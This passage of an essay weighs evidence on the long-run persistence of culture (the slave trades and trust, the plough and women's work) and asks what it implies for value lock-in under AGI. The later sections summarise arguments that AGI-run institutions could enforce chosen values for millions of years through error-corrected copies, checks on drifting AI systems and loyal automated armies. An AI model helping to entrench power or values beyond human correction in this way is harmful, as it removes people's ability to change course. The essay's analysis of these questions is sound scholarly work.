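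Sevilla's average of 0.11 gives more weight to more precise estimates, and about 99 per cent of the weight goes to two of the five. One is the −0.10 for the slave trades. The other, which Sevilla calculated himself, is 0.11 for a link between medieval self-government in Italian cities and medals for resisting fascism. He also averaged the sizes of the effects and ignored their signs, which gives a positive average even when there is only noise. The small standard error is therefore no guide to the size of a typical persistence effect.

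### The defence of persistence research

Hans-Joachim Voth co-wrote one of the criticised studies, which linked medieval pogroms to support for the Nazis. His survey of the field, *Persistence – Myth and Mystery* (2020), questions the validity of the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real, but concedes that misattributed causes and searches for significant results are common problems. Voth has most confidence in studies that compare similar traits at two dates, such as past and present levels of the same prejudice. Where cause and outcome are of different kinds, he wants a theory that predates the data analysis, because this limits how many combinations a researcher can try. The plough study meets that condition, since Boserup's theory is decades older.

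Voth cites a study by Louis Putterman and David Weil that bears on the spatial critique. They found that countries where states and farming began early tend to be richer today. They then replaced the history of each place with that of its inhabitants' ancestors, which makes a large difference in the Americas, where most people descend from migrants. The link with present income became much stronger, which would have no obvious explanation if the correlation arose only because neighbouring places resemble each other. Still, when Kelly tested their study in 2019, noise outperformed the historical variable in 35 per cent of runs, so the adjustment does not make a result immune to the critique.

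Bisin and Moro (2020), in *LATE for History*, ask what a historical instrument estimates. If a shock affects some groups more than others, an instrument gives the average effect only for those whose exposure the instrument changed, which is called the local average treatment effect (LATE). With distance from the coast as the instrument, researchers can estimate the effect of raids on groups that suffered more or fewer of them because of where they lived, but not on groups that slavers would have raided anyway.

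Uneven effects could also explain why the mistrust result depends so much on Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. Perhaps the slave trades did lasting damage to trust there and much less elsewhere. In that case Nunn and Wantchekon found a real effect, but their estimate would be a poor guide to the effects of such shocks in general.

The best remaining evidence for both studies comes from comparisons that Conley and Kelly did not test. Nunn and Wantchekon separated the effect of ancestry from that of place, and Alesina and colleagues compared women of different ethnic groups within the same district. When people of different origins live side by side, present conditions that vary smoothly across space cannot explain the differences between them. But neighbouring ancestral homelands that shared a history of raids or ploughing may also have shared a religion, a colonial power or a way of organising families,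 and these could explain the differences instead. To rule that out, someone would have to run the noise tests on the homelands themselves.

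## From persistence over centuries to lock-in under AI

Even if both findings are sound, they cover very little time by the standards of lock-in. The slave trades lasted more than 400 years, but Nunn and Wantchekon measured trust only about a century after the trades ended. The interval may be even shorter for the plough, since most of the descriptions that Alesina and colleagues used date from after 1800.

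### Four explanations that fit one survey

Nunn and Wantchekon offer four explanations of why mistrust outlasted the trade, and they have very different implications for the future.

Mistrust may sustain itself. Suppose you gain 1 from dealing with a stranger if he is honest and lose 2 if he cheats. On average, you gain from trusting strangers only if more than two-thirds of them are honest. If raids reduce that share from 80 per cent to 50, people stop dealing with strangers, honest traders lose the business that rewarded their honesty, and trust stays low after the raiders have gone. Economists call this a shift to another equilibrium. The shift doesn't fade over time, though a later shock could reverse it.

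Norms and institutions may also keep each other weak. In a model by Guido Tabellini, people inherit norms of cooperation from their parents and vote on how strictly the state enforces good behaviour. A less cooperative generation chooses weaker enforcement, which makes cheating more rewarding and gives the next generation even less reason to cooperate.

The shock may also still be fading, in which case trust will eventually recover. The remaining possibility is that slavers caught more of the trusting people, in which case culture need not have transmitted the effect. Nunn and Wantchekon say that their analysis cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

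Nunn and Wantchekon use East Germany to gauge how fast such effects fade. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that 45 years of communism had left East Germans more supportive of redistribution and state intervention than West Germans. The two groups were converging, and the gap seemed likely to close in one to two generations, which Nunn and Wantchekon put at 20 to 40 years. If the effects of the slave trades lasted as long in proportion to the trades themselves, they would persist for roughly 180 to 360 years. On this crude analogy, a century of mistrust would be unsurprising even if the effect is temporary.

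The German forecast may have predicted convergence too soon. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln (2023), in *Good Bye Lenin Revisited*, found that a gap remained 27 years after reunification, that convergence had slowed, and that even young East Germans had inherited some of the old preferences. The slowdown is hard to interpret because a gap that shrinks by a constant percentage each year also closes ever more slowly in absolute terms. This gap could eventually disappear or settle at a permanent level.

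Whether an effect fades or lasts makes a large difference over long periods. Suppose that 90 per cent of an effect survives each generation of 25 years. Then 66 per cent remains after 100 years and 1.5 per cent after 1,000 years. If the shock instead moved the society to a new equilibrium, the whole effect remains at both dates unless something reverses it. A single survey taken a century after the shock is consistent with both possibilities, because nobody knows how large the gap was initially. A gap of 0.2 points today may have been 0.2 all along, or it may have shrunk from 0.3.

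A second survey one generation later would be of limited help in estimating how fast an effect fades. If Nunn and Wantchekon's coefficient for trust in neighbours shrank by a tenth between surveys, the change would be 0.016, about half the coefficient's standard error. To keep even half its strength for a million years, an effect could lose only about one part in 58,000 per generation, which is far too little for any survey to detect. Sevilla's conclusion that the rate of fading is unknown will therefore be hard to overturn.

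Studies of immigrants give some idea of the rate, at least for people surrounded by another culture. *Sticky Traditions* (Giuliano 2026), a review of the field, cites work by Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, who could still detect the trust levels of the old country among immigrants' great-grandchildren, though the link weakened with each generation. Other research in the review compares many attitudes among the descendants of immigrants to the United States. Their views about trustworthiness, helpfulness and fairness converged fastest on American views, and their views on abortion, sexual morality and the role of government converged slowest, with gender roles in between. This suggests that mistrust is among the less durable effects of a shock. But most people in the African survey had not moved to another continent and were under less pressure to adapt.

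### Lasting gaps between changing societies

As with the valleys, a gap between groups can last while every group changes. If the share of women in paid work rose from 20 to 60 per cent in one country between 1900 and 2000, and from 35 to 75 per cent in another, the gap would be 15 points at both dates. Yet the country with the lower share in 2000 would have a far higher share than the other country had in 1900.

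Women's work shows how far such levels can move within a century. American women's participation in the workforce rose steeply in the twentieth century, and Giuliano describes a model by the economist Raquel Fernández that explains the rise as learning. In the model, few people at first know how a married woman's job will affect her family in the long run. As more women work, others have better evidence and revise their beliefs, so participation accelerates before levelling off. The model reproduces the S-shaped curve in participation over the past 120 years.

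Gaps between countries can shrink too, though apparently not at a steady rate. In *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Giuliano and Nunn (2021) compared women's labour force participation in 77 countries in 1970 and 2012. A country that was 10 points ahead in 1970 was on average only 3.3 points ahead in 2012, after controls for income, continent and other factors. They also compared participation in 2012 with women's share of farm work before industrialisation, measured from 0 to 100. A country 10 points higher on that scale had participation about 2.5 points higher in 2012. If a third of a difference survived every 42 years, only a ninth would survive 84 years, so the link with pre-industrial farm work should be much weaker than it is. Perhaps most of a difference disappears quickly and the rest lasts much longer. However, the two historical measures differ, and errors in either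 would distort the comparison.

Polygamy and cousin marriage have declined over time, but Giuliano and Nunn found that countries whose people descend from groups with these customs are still more likely to accept polygamy and still have more cousin marriages.

A stable ranking of countries bears on how much difference a past event made, because a country that historically used the plough might have more women in work today if it had not. The ranking is almost no evidence about which values will prevail in a thousand years. MacAskill's formula for long-run value concerns the difference an event makes, so longtermists can fairly count a lasting gap as a lasting effect. But the gap between plough and non-plough countries would have to close if women's participation in the workforce approached its maximum everywhere.

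### When culture persists less

Some societies drop their traditions quickly. Giuliano and Nunn mention the Puritans who settled Providence Island, off Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century and took up large-scale slavery and privateering. To explain why some cultures last longer than others, Giuliano and Nunn use a model in which each generation's environment changes with probability p, and old customs may then stop working. Traditionalists copy someone from the previous generation, which takes nothing from their payoff. Everyone else gives up c to find out what works now, and gains g by doing it. Anyone who makes the wrong choice loses g.

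Copying is a good strategy as long as someone has checked recently. As more people copy, customs become outdated, and the population settles where both strategies pay equally. Solving for the share of traditionalists at that point gives:

share = (c − p × g) / (c × (1 − p))

If finding out uses up half of what it gains, 89 per cent of people follow tradition when p is 0.1, and 33 per cent do when p is 0.4.

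To test the idea, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied across seventy 20-year generations between 500 and 1900. People whose ancestors lived with a less stable climate attached less importance to tradition. Differences in women's work also persisted less where the ancestral climate was less stable. The estimates imply that 66 per cent of a difference in 1970 remained in 2012 for the country with the most stable ancestral climate, and none for the country with the least stable.

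The evidence from individuals is in dispute. In a replication also called *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2024) reported that the code for several analyses did not match the text, and that most of the results became smaller and lost significance once they corrected the code. In *A Note on "Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change"* (2024), Giuliano and Nunn replied that their tables were correct and that the critics had used more restricted samples. A corrigendum has since dealt with some of the inconsistencies, but Bertoli and colleagues (2026) maintain in the journal version of their replication that several remain. They did not re-examine the country comparison of women's work, but Kelly's warning about spatial noise may apply to it because climate varies smoothly across the map.

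If the model is right, the arrival of AGI should at first make inherited culture less durable, since one generation's world would be a poor guide to the next's. Values would become more durable only if change later slowed.

The effects of an old event can also come and go. Broadstreet's *Time-varying persistence*, a blog post on research in historical political economy, describes several cases. During the Greek debt crisis, sales of German cars fell most in areas where the German army had massacred civilians in the Second World War, although earlier sales had shown no sign of hostility. In Ukraine, the communities that suffered most in Stalin's famine were the most opposed to Moscow early in the Second World War and around the Soviet collapse, when Moscow was weak. From 1946 to 1958, and again in recent times, they were less anti-Russian than others. A survey in the wrong year could miss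 such an effect or get its direction wrong. These cases make it harder to conclude that an event left no trace, but they give little support to lock-in, which requires values to keep shaping what people do.

### What AGI would change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI would make it technically feasible to keep a chosen set of values in force for at least millions of years. An institution would have to preserve the values, act on them faithfully and prevent anyone from disrupting it. The paper mostly leaves aside how likely anyone is to do this.

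Preserving values is the easiest part of lock-in. Parents pass on values they learned from their own parents, so copying errors accumulate over generations. A computer system can keep many copies of the same data and repair any that differ from the majority. Suppose each of nine copies has a 1 per cent chance of corruption every year, independently of the others, and the system repairs them annually. The chance that most of them fail in the same year is about one in 80 million. Over a million years, the chance of this happening is about 1 per cent. The data could include an entire AI mind, which later generations could question about cases its designers had never considered, whereas nobody can question the people who wrote the Bible.

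Acting on the values is harder, because the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued its goals, and *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to build them. Such systems might also change their values as they learned. To guard against this, the institution could reload the original version of an AI and ask whether it approves of what its successors are doing, or ask many copies and take a majority vote. In the extreme case, it could forbid whole lines of philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors are less certain of this step than of the other two.

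To prevent disruption, the institution would need uncontested military and economic power. Past regimes have fallen to foreign armies, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years, and to the deaths of leaders, new technologies and rebellions. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems need not age, and an automated army loyal to the institution would not join a coup. New technologies would also stop causing upheaval once people had invented every major one. However, it is uncertain how much ageing matters. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would rule only four years longer if nobody aged.

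MacAskill builds on this work in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He writes that an action can have lasting influence only if its effects meet three conditions. They must be path-dependent, meaning that they could easily not have occurred had history gone differently. They must also last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime and predictably change the expected value of the future.

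MacAskill thinks several developments could meet these conditions this century. Besides setting up institutions run by AGI, rulers might live indefinitely, design the preferences of the next generation or make their own beliefs unshakeable. Even a short hold on power might be enough to start with. A government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such steps cover more than a million years, and if each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing them all would be 17 per cent. A norm that loses a tenth of its strength every 25 years would have vanished long before then. The government lasts longer because its steps are assumed to keep getting longer, which is not guaranteed.

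A reader of *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary for Forethought, objected that several AI institutions with conflicting values might fight indefinitely, and natural selection would continue to determine which values survived. MacAskill's essay contains a partial answer, which is that each institution could keep what it held if defence became much easier than attack. He accepts that such advantages have always been temporary in the past, but thinks advanced technology, and especially the settlement of distant star systems, could make them last.

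### Inherited norms and enforced values

Neither argument depends on the economic studies. *AGI and Lock-in* bases its argument on error correction and military power, and its historical cases are about the fall of regimes. MacAskill's bibliography lists no persistence study. Both arguments assume that values have usually not lasted, since they treat death and upheaval as obstacles to lock-in that AGI could remove. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles.

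The studies could still matter in a more limited way, because a value only has to survive until someone builds an institution that can preserve it. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may turn out to have influenced the far future, if their liberal ideas last until the United States builds AGI-enforced institutions around them. A century or two is the right timescale for this, and even a fading effect might last long enough. But the builders of those institutions would have to hold those values, and average survey answers are a poor guide to what a small group of powerful people believe.

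Values preserved with AGI would also last in a different way. No one planned for African parents to teach their children mistrust, and no one has to enforce it. A ruler who used AGI to preserve a constitution would choose its values deliberately and act against anyone who departed from them. Religious persecutions are closer parallels to this than the slave trades or the plough, and they have both succeeded and failed. MacAskill cites the crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, which killed about 200,000 of them. The sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. He also cites Mary I of England, who had Protestants burned, but Elizabeth I was executing Catholics soon afterwards.

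Giuliano's review includes modern attempts by governments to shape values. A textbook reform in China made students more trusting of officials and more sceptical of free markets, as the government intended. But when American states banned German from schools after the First World War, German Americans became more likely to marry one another and less likely to volunteer for military service. Such failures depended on people who could resent a policy or outlive its author. A government that could design its citizens' preferences would not face the same resistance, so these failures are weak evidence against lock-in under AGI.

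### Whether long-run effects usually disappear

Thorstad draws a pessimistic lesson from persistence research. He thinks that economists struggle to find large lasting effects, as we would expect if most actions have none. Half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the places that suffered most and least. He accepts the slave-trade and plough studies as possible exceptions, with three reservations. Critics such as Kelly and Sevilla have challenged many such findings, the findings are rare, and most of the events also had short-term effects of comparable importance. For example, the slave trades killed and enslaved millions of people, apart from any lasting effect on trust.

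The critiques give Thorstad less than he needs, because they cast doubt on some apparent counterexamples without showing that the effects are absent.

Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists had answered Thorstad's criticisms. A commenter, Trammell, responded with two objections, one of them to Thorstad's observation that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Trammell pointed out that the cities might still be ten years behind the path they would otherwise have followed, and might remain so. This is a fair distinction between regaining an earlier population and catching up with that path, but it does not explain why heavily and lightly bombed areas ended up alike.

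Trammell's other objection is that Thorstad's argument does not apply to asteroid monitoring. Thorstad grants that long-term benefits may have justified an American programme to track dangerous asteroids, since extinction is permanent and astronomers can predict impacts. Trammell replied that anyone deciding where to give a dollar can give it to asteroid monitoring, so long-term effects could decide every such choice. Other commenters objected that most longtermists prioritise AI, where the evidence is much poorer.

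MacAskill answers the worry about fading by arguing that AGI would remove its causes. That leaves Thorstad's argument about washing out, that when nobody can tell whether an action's lasting effects will be good or bad, the possibilities largely cancel in its expected value. Thorstad gives the example of OpenAI. Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time, put at least $30 million into the company in the hope of making the industry more cautious, but they may have helped to fund dangerous systems instead.

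MacAskill replies that many people who share this doubt already make similar predictions. If people work to prevent an AI takeover because they think a civilisation run by AI would be worse than one run by humans, they are judging the quality of the far future. He sees no strong reason to allow that judgement while ruling out others, such as whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. But it is easier to judge which outcome is better than to know which action today would bring it about, and the OpenAI example concerns the second problem.
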